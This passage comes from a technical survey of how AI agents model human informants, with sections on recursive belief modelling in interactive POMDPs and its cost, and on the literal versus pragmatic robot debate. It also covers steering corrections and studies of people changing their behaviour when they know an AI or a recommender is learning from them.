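Each of these POMDPs can be hard to solve on its own. Planning a fixed number of moves ahead is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. No known method always solves such problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Planning without a time limit is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi take both results from ordinary POMDPs. The difficulty comes from planning with hidden information, so even an agent at level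 0 faces it. Both results concern the worst case, and a program can solve a small problem like the tiger game quickly.

In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, such as a 0.7 probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves, one for each position of the tiger, giving the probability of each number the other player might have in mind. A level-2 belief spreads probability over such pairs of curves. Since a curve can have any shape, there is no limit to how many numbers it may take to describe one. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that a program's level-2 belief must therefore leave some level-1 beliefs without any probability, and that the same is true at every higher level.

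A designer can avoid this problem by allowing only curves with a fixed number of parameters or a short list of candidates. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz allowed just two possible level-1 beliefs in their level-2 tests on the tiger game. The agent can then calculate everything it needs, but it will misread an informant whose beliefs are not close to any on the list.

### Interactive particle filters

A particle filter represents a belief by a set of samples, called particles, and moves them forward as new evidence arrives. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz extend this to nested beliefs. Each particle in their interactive particle filter contains a possible state of the world and a model of the other player, whose belief may itself be a set of particles. For each particle, the program

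1. solves the other player's problem and picks one of her best actions;
2. samples the next state of the world;
3. makes a copy for each observation she might receive and updates her belief in each, running the same filter one level down if that belief is nested too;
4. weights each copy by the probability of her observation and of the agent's own.

It then draws a new set of the original size, choosing each copy with probability proportional to its weight. If the agent in the tiger game starts with two particles, one for each position of the tiger, and hears one growl, the procedure produces the four weighted cases in the earlier table.

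Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared the filter with a program that covers the possible beliefs with a regular grid. These are the times for a single belief update in the two-player tiger game, on a computer of the early 2000s:

| Strategy level | Particles or grid points | Particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.15 s | 22 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.33 s | 1 min 25 s |
| 2 | 500 | 2 min 23 s | 34 min 40 s |
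| 2 | 1,000 | 11 min 41 s | 77 min |

With 500 particles, the filter is almost 150 times as fast as the grid at level 1, but only about 15 times as fast at level 2. The filter itself is almost a thousand times slower at level 2 than at level 1. If level 3 slowed it by the same factor again, a single update at that level, which a pragmatic agent needs, would take more than a day and a half on the same machine. A modern computer would be much faster, but each level would still multiply the work. With N particles per level and one other player, an agent at level l has to solve up to N^l models, which for 500 particles is 250,000 at level 2 and 125 million at level 3. Level 2 also needs considerably more particles than level 1 for the same accuracy.

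The error has a guaranteed bound only at level 1, and that bound is loose. In one test with 100 particles and two moves to plan, the largest observed loss was 5.6 points, while the theorem's bound was about 65. At higher levels, a slight error in the other player's estimated belief can completely change her predicted action, as with the second hint in the earlier example. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could not find a useful bound for this case.

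Looking further ahead also takes a lot of computation. The two-player tiger game has three actions and six possible observations, so one belief can lead to 18 others after one move, 324 after two and more than 100,000 after four. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduce the number of beliefs by considering only a random sample of the observations. Sampling cut the time for planning four moves from about 19 minutes to under 3, and allowed the program to plan seven moves in 12 minutes. Without sampling, the program ran out of memory at five. In a larger problem about a reconnaissance drone, with only three possible observations, sampling saved little time over two or three moves because the sample usually included most of the observations.

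They also suggest using fewer particles for more deeply nested beliefs, since these are less likely to affect what the agent should do. That seems reasonable where Weinstein and Yildiz's condition holds and each order of belief matters less than the one before. Without a reason like this, the agent would lose accuracy, because the error bound for nested sampling is tightest when every layer has the same number of samples.

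### Assuming that everyone sees everything

Another way to save time is to remove the hidden information. A Markov decision process (MDP) is like a POMDP, except that the player always sees the full state. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions for Interacting with Self-Interested Agents*, build a recursive model from MDPs.

In a nested MDP, a level-0 player treats the other player's moves as random and finds the best action in every state. Higher-level players respond to a mixture of all the lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model of the guessing game. Each solution lists what to do in each state, so the program can store it and reuse it at every higher level. A level-3 player therefore needs to solve only six MDPs, including its own, compared with the 1,000 POMDPs in the earlier example. For level k, h steps and |S| states, the running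 time is proportional to k·h·|S|², so doubling the level doubles the time.

Hoang and Low tested this on a simulated road junction with more than 18,000 states, where an autonomous car had to cross the path of another driver. Over 800 crossings, the cars at levels 1 and 2 had lower combined penalties for delays and accidents than the car at level 0. The other driver was a program designed on the assumption that the autonomous car would move at random, so the test doesn't show how well the method predicts people.

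An agent that learns from an informant always lacks some information, so it cannot use a nested MDP alone. Hoang and Low's *I-POMDP Lite* lets the agent be uncertain about the state but predicts the other player with a nested MDP. In a competitive game with ten states, it planned three moves ahead in 0.45 seconds. A leading approximate solver for interactive POMDPs took 177 seconds to plan two moves and ran out of memory when planning three. The simpler method also scored higher, 17.4 points to 13.3, even against exactly the type of opponent that the more complex method assumed. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to its ability to plan further ahead. They also prove that its loss from mispredicting the other player grows at most linearly with the prediction error.

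For an agent with an informant, that error could be large. The imagined player sees the full state and believes that the agent sees it too, so she has no reason to tell or show the agent anything. The agent will therefore treat whatever she does as the act of a literal informant. *I-POMDP Lite* is fast because it leaves out the beliefs that would make her teach. It is better suited to traffic, where both drivers can see most of what matters, than to teaching.

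### Using what the human knows

In an assistance game, the robot needs to stay uncertain about what the human wants, but the human knows what she wants, and a designer can make use of that. Planning for a team whose members each have private information is NEXP-complete in general, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. An assistance game is easier because only the human has private information.

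Researchers had already shown how to turn the game into a POMDP. An imaginary coordinator, who knows only what the robot knows, chooses the robot's action and gives the human a set of instructions, with one action for each goal she might have. If she has five possible actions and four possible goals, there are 5⁴ = 625 such sets. With ten goals there are almost 10 million, and the coordinator has to consider all of them at every step.

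Malik and colleagues avoid this by changing how the program applies the Bellman equation. Because the human knows her own goal and can see everything the robot learns from, the program can find her best action for each goal separately instead of comparing complete sets of instructions. With ten goals and five actions, it compares 50 options. This reduces the computation by an exponential factor without making the solution worse, and it also works for a human who is not perfectly rational. Malik and colleagues added the method to several existing POMDP solvers, which could then handle more goals and more actions for both players. In the solutions to these larger games, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

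Unlike *I-POMDP Lite*, this method keeps the human's reasons to teach. But like Fisac and colleagues' solution, it assumes that she knows what the robot believes and how it will respond. The remaining problem is still a POMDP, so it can be hard to solve when there are many states or a long planning horizon.

### Training networks in advance

Designers can also do much of the calculation before the agent meets anyone. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) train neural networks to generate hypotheses about what the players at each level might want or believe. They start by simulating players at the lowest level, then use the trained networks to speed up the inference needed to simulate the next level. For a real episode, the networks generate a few hypotheses, and the program weights each one by how well it explains what the players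 did, correcting for how likely the networks were to generate it.

In one test, a simulated player called Alice tries to put two of ten blocks next to each other, while Bob tries either to help or to hinder her. Neither knows the other's goal. An observer has to work out what Bob is doing, which depends on what Bob thinks Alice is doing. The 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible goals for Bob make 90 hypotheses. With the networks' suggestions, the program checked only six hypotheses and was about as accurate as one that checked all 90. Random suggestions worked much less well.

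The network that guessed Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time. That was enough because it only had to produce a useful shortlist for the explicit model of the players to work from. A network trained to name Bob's goal directly, without nested reasoning, did poorly. In a second test, with drivers at a junction, nine of the 72 hypotheses were enough. The method still did better than the alternatives when Jha and colleagues added a fourth car or made one driver inattentive, though neither had appeared in training.

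With the networks, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of levels, but each level multiplies it by a smaller number. If an agent needs only a tenth of the hypotheses at each of three levels, it does a thousandth of the work. However, Jha and colleagues produced the training episodes with players that used exact inference, so someone still has to do a large part of that computation once. They tested the method only up to level 2, one level below what a pragmatic agent needs, and only on simulated players. A shortlist based on simulated informants may leave out what a real person wants.

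An alternative is to have a network do the whole belief update internally. Jha and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, by Han and Gmytrasiewicz, that can choose actions but cannot output its estimate of the other player's goals or the uncertainty in that estimate. An agent that needs to measure its uncertainty, for instance to decide when to ask a question, would have trouble using such a system.

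### Rules of thumb and questions

People adapt what they say to their listeners without obvious effort, and they may not always use recursion to do it. *Recipient design in human communication* uses the example of a woman giving a stranger directions to a supermarket. She may use simpler words if he has a foreign accent, and she may tell him how to drive there if he is in a car. Both changes help him understand her, but she could make them by following simple rules about accents and cars, without working out what he believes. Researchers disagree about how much people rely on such rules.

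If an informant uses rules of thumb, an agent can learn them from examples of how people speak or teach, and use them as its informant model. This takes little computation because the model contains no second agent. It also captures habits that the recursive models miss. For example, Ouyang and Frank's participants tended to follow a correct string with a nearly identical wrong one. But a learned rule may fail when the informant adapts to a listener unlike those in the examples.

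An agent can also ask the informant for clarification. In *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) compare pragmatic reasoning with repair, in which people notice a problem in a conversation and sort it out together. Using simulations and complexity analysis, they found that even a simple form of repair can reduce the computation needed, though it makes the conversation longer.

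The blue square example shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose the agent hears "blue" and can ask "Square or circle?" before choosing. A wrong choice carries a penalty of 1, asking carries a penalty of c, and the answer is always clear. The agent should ask whenever its chance of choosing wrongly is greater than c. With β at 1, that chance is 0.5 for a literal agent and 0.4 at depth 1, and further reasoning never brings it below 1/3. If c is less than 1/3, the agent should therefore ask at any depth, so the recursion doesn't change what it does.

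When the penalty for asking is a little higher, deeper reasoning can save the agent from asking, but the gain is small. At a penalty of 0.45, an agent of depth 1 does better to choose the blue square without asking, and gains 0.05 on average. At a penalty of 0.35, an agent would need depth 3 to skip the question, and would then gain only about 0.002. Reasoning helps most when the penalty is very high or asking is impossible. For example, the mushroom expert's advice has to guide choices at patches she will never see, and someone who recorded a demonstration last year may not be around to explain it.

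Questions are most valuable where the recursion gets stuck. In the grass example, this happens when β is 1 and the agent starts out 90% sure that grass is allowed, and one honest answer would tell the agent whether it is.

However, an agent will ask only if it recognises that it is unsure, and how unsure it is depends on its informant model. With β at 4, an agent of depth 1 that hears "blue" is about 90% sure of the blue square and won't ask a question that carries a penalty of 0.2. If the speaker was in fact literal and picked a true word at random, the agent will be wrong half the time.

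## What happens when the agent assumes the wrong depth

People seldom tell a robot whether they are teaching it or just doing a task, so a designer may have to choose an informant model without knowing which kind of informant the agent will meet. Milli and Dragan ask whether a literal or a pragmatic agent is the safer choice. Their general proof and their test on data from people both favour the literal agent, though neither settles the question.

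### Ranking the four pairings

The proof covers every game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff, U. U can be the reward they earn together, as in an assistance game, or how often the robot identifies the right goal. H0 and H1 denote the literal and pedagogic human, and R0 and R1 denote the literal and pragmatic robot.

Milli and Dragan make two assumptions. Each robot is a best response to the human it expects, so no other robot would earn more with her. The pedagogic human is an improving response, which means only that she does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The ranking then takes three lines:

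1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 improves on H0 when the robot is R0.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The literal robot also has the better worst case, because its lowest payoff is U(H0, R0) and the pragmatic robot's is U(H0, R1), which is never higher. The same argument works for any level and the one above it, so a designer who can't decide between depth 1 and depth 2 gets the better worst case from depth 1.

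The second line is the weakest, because a person who tries to teach can make things worse. The sloppy teacher in the grass example takes the pavement only 66% of the time when grass is forbidden. If grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden at the start, a literal agent that has to guess whether it is allowed is right 66% of the time with her and 75% of the time with someone who is just walking. A pragmatic agent that expects this teacher makes the same guesses, so it is also right 75% of the time with the walker. The pragmatic agent therefore does better with the walker than the literal agent does with the teacher, which reverses the theorem's main comparison. The first and third lines still hold, since they depend only on how the agents respond.

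### When the pragmatic agent wins on average

The theorem compares the payoffs of the two mismatched pairs, but these pairs contain different people. Part of the literal robot's advantage comes from having a more helpful human. A designer usually chooses only the robot, and needs to know how much each robot would lose with the same person:

G = U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0), the loss from treating a teacher as literal

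L = U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1), the loss from treating a literal person as a teacher

Neither is negative, but the theorem doesn't say which is larger. If a share q of informants are pedagogic, the pragmatic robot gains q·G and loses (1 − q)·L compared with the literal one. It therefore does better on average when

q > L / (G + L)

Suppose an agent in the grass example starts out 70% sure that grass is allowed. It sees one walk and guesses. After seeing the informant on the pavement, a literal agent gives "not allowed" a probability of 0.46, so it guesses "allowed" whatever it sees. A pragmatic agent that expects the proportional rule reaches 0.55 and guesses "not allowed". They are right this often:

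| Agent | Informant is just walking | Informant is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 70% | 70% |
| Pragmatic | 65% | 75.5% |

The pragmatic agent loses 5 percentage points of accuracy (L) with informants who aren't teaching and gains 5.5 (G) with those who are, so it does better on average if more than 48% of informants are teaching. If the teachers always walk on the grass when it is allowed, the pragmatic agent is right every time with them, so G rises to 30 points and the threshold falls to 14%.

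An agent that knows q could instead use an informant model that mixes the two kinds of people in the right proportions. In this example it would gain nothing over the better of the two simple agents, because it would switch from one guess to the other at the same 48%. If it doesn't know q and the designer cares most about the worst case, the literal agent is the better choice, as long as the teachers are competent enough for the second line of the proof to hold.

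### Sixty people on coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the 60 participants in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Half the participants only did the task, while the other half also earned a bonus based on the points scored by a learner who watched them.

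The robots started with equal belief in all eight reward functions, watched a demonstration, and named the one they found most probable. For the informant models, Milli and Dragan used those of Ho and colleagues, with the settings that had best matched how people behaved. The literal human makes a softmax choice at each step. The pedagogic human does too, but adds a term to the reward:

modified reward = reward + κ · (rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

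The parameter κ sets how much she cares about teaching.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot with non-teachers did significantly worse than the literal robot with teachers. With teachers, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one, but that difference was not significant. The data therefore don't show that a literal robot is better for people who teach, only that the pragmatic robot didn't have its expected advantage. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, so the problem is that real people differ from the model.

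Not everyone who was asked to teach did so in the way the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model was the best fit for 89.7% of the non-teachers, but the pedagogic model was the best fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

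Another model let each person switch between teaching and just doing the task from one step to the next. The best estimate for the whole group was that people followed the pedagogic rule half the time. Even a 1% share of the other rule made the model fit much better than either pure version, perhaps because a pure model gives almost no probability to some steps that people take. If everyone mixed the rules equally, the pragmatic robot would still be right 97% of the time. With the shares estimated for each person, which varied a lot, it was right 90% of the time.

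This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the simulated pragmatic robot still beats the literal one, but with real teachers it did not. People must therefore depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. The model may be wrong to assume that the demonstrator knows exactly what the observer believes at every step, an assumption that Ho and colleagues themselves question. A teacher who isn't sure the observer has understood might repeat herself where the model predicts that she will move on.

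Ho and colleagues' human observers, by contrast, learned more when they believed that the demonstrator was teaching. This suggests that the pragmatic robot failed because its model of teaching was poor, and that a learner with a better model can benefit from expecting to be taught.

### A better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried the obvious remedy of a more accurate informant model, giving the pragmatic robot the one that mixes the two rules step by step. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, but the robot inferred their reward functions no more accurately.

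They use a small example to show how a model can get better at predicting behaviour and worse at revealing what caused it. Set in a kitchen, it has a person who wants soup or salad and first reaches for a pot, a knife or a bowl. The robot starts with even odds. It has records of nine people, along with two models of how people choose:

| | Pot | Knife | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wanted soup | 2 | 1 | 0 |
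| Both models, soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| People who wanted salad | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First model, salad | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, salad | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each model's score as a predictor is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine choices. The first model scores (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ and the second scores (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, so the first score is four times the second.

Each model's score as a basis for inference is the product of the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to what each person wanted. A pot always means soup and a bowl always means salad, so only the three people who took a knife affect the score. The first model makes soup and salad equally likely after a knife, and scores (1/2)³ = 0.125. The second model gives better inferences, even though it is the worse predictor. It makes salad twice as likely as soup after a knife, and scores (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148.

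The preprint gives the last score as (1/3)(2/3)³, or about 0.099, but the exponent must be 2 because only two of the people who took a knife wanted salad. An exponent of 3 would make the second model worse on both counts, and the example would no longer work.

The result in this example depends on the robot's prior. The first model matches the recorded choices exactly and does worse only because the robot assumes even odds when twice as many of these people wanted salad. The second model's mistake about the knife happens to offset this error. If the robot started with the right odds, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128.

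A correct prior would not always solve the problem. When both models are wrong, one can score better on prediction by capturing details unrelated to the goal, such as how fast people walk, and still be worse at telling goals apart. Milli and Dragan mention that a designer could fit the model directly for inference, but this is harder because each score then involves a sum over all possible goals.

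### Inferring whether she is teaching

A robot could also try to work out how each person teaches. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, give it a joint belief about the goal θ and the person's teaching strategy φ:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ, φ) · b(θ, φ)

In Losey and O'Malley's first simulation, a person points to one short screw, and the robot then sorts ten screws into short and long. Some people tend to choose a screw close to the boundary, which gives the robot more information. Others choose any short screw at random. The researchers compared robots that always assumed one strategy, a robot that mixed the two in fixed proportions, and a robot that updated its belief about the strategy.

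After one screw, the fixed-mixture robot and the updating robot make the same number of errors, since neither has had a chance to learn about the person. With more screws from the same person, the updating robot does better. In one test, 90% of people chose screws near the boundary, but the robots began by treating both strategies as equally likely. The fixed-mixture robot did worse than one that assumed everyone used the more common strategy, while the updating robot eventually performed as well as one that had known each person's strategy from the start.

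A second simulation used grids of 64 squares, and φ, which ran from −1 to 1, determined how far a demonstration leaned towards squares with low or high rewards. The updating robot lost less reward than robots that assumed φ = −1 or φ = 1, at every combination of settings. But the simulated people's φ values were spread evenly over the whole range, so these were the two worst guesses on average. The comparison left out the natural alternative, φ = 0, which is the standard model of someone just doing the task.

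Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that a person's real strategy may not be among those the robot considers. When their simulated people took some actions completely at random, the updating robot kept its advantage. But random slips are easier to cope with than a consistent habit the robot misreads, and Milli and Dragan's results suggest that real teachers have such habits. All of Losey and O'Malley's users were simulated, and none had an explicit model of what the robot would infer.

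Learning a person's depth can also take a long time. Suppose an agent in the blue square example starts out thinking the speaker is equally likely to be literal, choosing any true word at random, or pedagogic, and it finds out after each round which object she meant. If she is pedagogic with β = 1, the agent typically needs about 80 rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1 that she is pedagogic. With β = 4, it needs about ten. Learning is slow when the two kinds of speaker differ only slightly in the words they choose, but then mistaking one for the other does less harm.

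People's descriptions contain evidence of different strategies. McMahan and Stone (2020), in *Analyzing Speaker Strategy in Referential Communication*, fitted a model with a hidden strategy variable to a collection of descriptions and found utterances that systematically reflected different kinds of reasoning. It is less clear whether an agent gains much by using this evidence. In Jacob and colleagues' colour game, estimating how many rounds of reasoning speakers had completed improved the listener's accuracy by less than one percentage point at best.

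### The argument from control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer a different reply to Milli and Dragan. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to a person's actions, whether or not its model of her is accurate. She therefore has more control over the outcome, and the robot is less likely to persist in a confident mistake.

A block game shows how pragmatic inference can help. When the prior probability of the wide shape is 0.1, a literal robot always finishes the tall one, but a pragmatic robot lets the human choose by placing her block at the side for wide or on top for tall.

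But someone who hasn't thought about the robot will not use this code reliably. If she wants the tall shape, she places her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds towards the wide one. If people want the two shapes as often as the robot expects, the average rewards are:

| Robot | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pragmatic | 1.1 | 2 |

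By the break-even formula, the pragmatic robot is better on average only if more than 78% of people are pedagogic. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the threshold falls to 14%.

Milli and Dragan's theorem concerns the payoff people get from what they actually do, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider the payoff people could get if they knew how the robot would respond. The second matters more when the same person uses the robot repeatedly and can see what went wrong. In the block game with a prior of 0.1, if the pragmatic robot misreads someone once, she loses 2 points and can avoid the mistake from then on by putting her block on top. With the literal robot, she loses an average of 0.2 points per game whatever she learns, because it never builds the wide shape. After ten games, this average loss adds up to the same 2 points.

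This assumes that she works out the code from one failure and that the robot keeps to it. A robot that responds strongly to cues will also respond strongly to accidents, such as a block she puts down carelessly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's calculations don't test the argument, because the human in them behaves as the pragmatic robot assumes. So their claim that accuracy doesn't matter is still a conjecture, though a plausible one for tools that people use often.

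### Tests with people since 2019

The most direct evidence comes from program synthesis, in which a computer finds a program that fits a user's examples. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020), 48 people recruited online each instructed two robots, one literal and one pragmatic, in random order. They placed a few symbols on a grid of 49 squares to get each robot to reproduce patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles. After each symbol, the robot showed its best guess from 17,976 possible patterns. People communicated more efficiently with the pragmatic robot.

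This is a fair test of depth because every pattern fits exactly 49 examples, one for each square. An agent that expects randomly chosen true examples often has a reason to favour narrower hypotheses, which can give it some of the benefits of pragmatic reasoning even if it doesn't expect a teacher. Here no pattern is narrower than another, so the pragmatic robot's advantage must come from its assumptions about how people choose examples.

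In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller test in which eight people gave example strings to convey a regular expression (a formula describing a set of strings). The full pragmatic calculation was too slow for live use, so the researchers simulated conversations between a pedagogic speaker and a pragmatic listener in advance, and combined the listener's preferences into a single ranking of all the expressions. During the test, the program only had to discard the expressions that didn't fit the examples and pick the highest-ranked one left. It found the right expression 93.75% of the time, compared with 65.63% for a literal program.

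Some of that gain may have little to do with teaching. In the paper's worked example, the string 01 fits both "some zeros, then exactly one 1" and "some zeros, then any number of 1s". The literal program gives each expression a probability of 0.5, while the pragmatic one gives the narrower expression 0.74. But the narrower expression fits only two of the example's four strings, and the broader one fits all four. A literal agent that assumed the string was chosen at random from those that match would already give the narrower expression 0.67.

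Sumers and colleagues' advice experiment, in which a pragmatic reading earned more than a literal one, points the same way as these two studies.

These successes are compatible with the result from the coloured tiles. In both synthesis studies, people saw the program's guess after each example and could adjust to it. Pu and colleagues expected people to adjust, and suggest that users can quickly learn a pragmatic program's conventions. The mushroom experts got no such feedback, but they chose their words from menus, so the listener knew every alternative. Someone walking across coloured tiles has no menu and gets no feedback from the robot, and her path can differ from the model's at every step.

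All three studies also asked people to convey a message, so none paired a pragmatic agent with people who were acting without trying to communicate. The theorem predicts that the agent will do worst in that case.

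## Informants who correct or steer the agent

Someone who tells a driver to go "a little slower" means slower than the car's current speed, so nobody can tell from her words alone what speed she wants. Corrections to an AI agent are similar. The informant has usually seen what the agent believes or does, and she chooses her words to change that belief or behavior to the one she wants. To interpret her, the agent has to consider what she thought it believed and how she expected it to respond.

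### Saying 40 to mean 30

Suppose a kitchen assistant estimates that a loaf needs 20 more minutes in the oven, and the informant knows that it needs 30. She has noticed that the assistant only moves halfway towards any number she gives it, so she says "40". The result depends on what the agent does with her number:

| What she says | Agent moves halfway | Agent takes her at her word |
|---|---|---|
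| 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 | 25 | 30 |

There can be a good reason to move halfway. If the agent thinks a literal informant's number is about as accurate as its own estimate, it makes sense to average the two. This is also the rule Gmytrasiewicz suggested for a listener at level 0, with the weight w set to ½. An informant who says "40" is planning for such a listener, and a pragmatic agent can work backwards from her plan. If x is the right answer, e the estimate she thinks the agent has, and w the share of the distance she expects it to move, she says

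m = e + (x − e)/w

and the agent can recover the answer as

x = e + w · (m − e)

Neither formula includes the agent's actual estimate, because her choice depends only on what she thinks that estimate is. Suppose the display still shows 10, although the agent has since moved to 20. To bring the agent to 30, she says "50", since 30 is halfway from 10 to 50. An agent that assumes she knows about the 20 will take her to mean 35.

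If she expects the agent to take her at her word, w is 1 and e drops out of the formula, so she says "30" whatever she thinks the agent believes. This is a good reason to build agents that accept plain corrections and make it obvious that they do. Any other value of w also works if both sides use it, but they must first agree on one, as with the red and blue buttons.

Stored corrections can also mislead a newer version of the assistant. Suppose a designer saves the "40" and uses it to train a version that already estimates 30. If this version moves halfway to 40, it ends up at 35, further from the truth than before. The designer can avoid this by saving the estimate the informant was looking at along with what she said.

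### When she can correct it again

An informant who can see the agent's new estimate can correct it again. If the agent moves a share a of the distance from its estimate to the number she says, and she chooses that number expecting it to move a share w, each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a/w. Suppose the correct value is 30 and the agent starts at 20. If she says "30" each time and the agent moves halfway, its estimate rises to 25, 27.5 and then 28.75. If she expects a halfway move but the agent adopts whatever number she says, she says "40" and its estimate jumps to 40. She then says "20" to bring it back to 30, the estimate drops to 20, and the cycle repeats. If she expects the agent to move only a third of the way and it still adopts her number, each correction doubles the size of the error.

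An agent that will receive several corrections is therefore safer moving too little than too far. But most people would notice the jump to 40 and stop exaggerating. If the agent has by then learned to read their numbers as exaggerations, it will be wrong again. Losey and O'Malley, whose robot infers each person's teaching style, assume that this style stays constant and doesn't depend on what the robot does. They suggest that a robot could handle changes by gradually forgetting old evidence.

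### Mistaken or misleading?

So far we have assumed that the informant knows the answer and wants the agent to learn it. Shafto, Eaves, Navarro and Perfors (2012) drop both assumptions and have the learner infer the informant's knowledge and helpfulness together.

Suppose an agent asks a colleague which of two rooms a meeting is in, and later finds out whether she was right. It starts out 80% sure that she knows such things and 90% sure that she is helpful, and treats the two as independent. If she knows and is helpful, she always tells the truth. If she knows and is unhelpful, she always names the wrong room. If she doesn't know, she guesses. The agent's beliefs about her then change like this:

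| Informant | At the start | After one false answer | After three false answers | After one true and one false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, helpful | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Knows, unhelpful | 8% | 44% | 76% | 0% |
| Doesn't know, helpful | 18% | 50% | 21% | 90% |
| Doesn't know, unhelpful | 2% | 6% | 2% | 10% |

After one false answer, the agent considers the informant equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful. If it then learns that she had seen the schedule, it can be certain that she misled it. If it learns that she hadn't, the probability it assigns to her being unhelpful returns to 10%. Evidence about what she knew therefore changes what the agent should conclude about her motives, although the two were unrelated before she spoke.

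Repeated false answers suggest that the informant knows the right room and is deliberately naming the other one, because someone who was guessing would be right about half the time. After three false answers, the agent should expect the next to be false with a probability of 88%, so it would do better to go to the room she doesn't name. A mixture of true and false answers suggests that she doesn't know, in which case her answers are no use.

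These results depend on considering only a small set of possibilities. If informed, helpful people slip one time in twenty, a single false answer still leaves a 17% chance that she is one of them. She might also have the two rooms' names mixed up, which would make her wrong every time without any bad intent. Telling her which room is which would help distinguish confusion from deception, since a confused person would then start answering correctly and someone with a reason to mislead would not.

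An agent that judges the informant only by whether her statements are true may also come to distrust someone who steered it correctly. In the kitchen, the informant who said "40" was knowledgeable and helpful, but her statement was false, so an agent that later learned the right time would mark her down. It should judge her by where she expected its estimate to end up. If she expects the agent to move halfway from the displayed time to the time she states, she will say "40" when the display shows 20 and "20" when it shows 40, aiming at 30 both times. Someone who secretly wants the loaf to bake for 40 minutes would say "60" in the first case and "40" in the second. If the informant were guessing, her targets would be scattered.

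### Training an AI to be fair

An agent needs to consider such adjustments only if people make them. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) warn engineers that people change their behaviour in response to a system they use, so a designer must also consider how people will predict and interpret it. Recent experiments have tested whether people act differently when they know a system is learning from them.

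One set of experiments uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other, the responder, rejects the proposal. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half labelled as coming from an AI and half from another person. The responder's share ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

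The people training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other group did (p = 0.01). The test statistic implies a modest difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups treated fair offers alike, and whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

Rejecting an offer cost participants real money, but very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 meant losing 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Stakes this small make it hard to tell how much people would give up to teach an AI something.

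They might also have been training the AI for their own benefit, since they expected to meet it again. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told some people that only others would face the AI they trained. These people also rejected more unfair offers. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the change in behaviour across five studies and finds that it persisted after training ended. An agent that later watches the same people may therefore see behaviour they adopted to train an AI, even though they are no longer trying to teach.

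These results don't prove that people were thinking about what the AI would learn. In the 2023 experiment, the training group also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and people may stick to their principles more when they feel watched. In WashU's news release about the 2024 paper, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool also cautions that participants may not have had future consequences in mind.

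A follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, supports this caution. In its three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. To earn as much as possible, participants should have accepted unfair offers, both for the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers. They rejected them anyway, which suggests that they were following their sense of fairness rather than planning ahead. An agent that assumed they were training it for profit would misinterpret their choices.

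How the agent should allow for this depends on what it is meant to learn. Choices made during training will make people seem more demanding than they are, which would mislead an agent that has to predict which offers they accept in ordinary life. The same choices may be better evidence than everyday behaviour if the agent has to learn how people think money should be divided.

### Listeners who train their recommendations

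Users of music and video services have more to gain from steering a system, because it chooses what plays next. A service usually assumes that someone who clicks "like" enjoys the song. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) compares this naive user, who does whatever is most enjoyable now, with a strategic user, who acts to maximize the total enjoyment she expects from all her future recommendations. The strategic user's choices depend on how she thinks the algorithm works, whether or not she is right.

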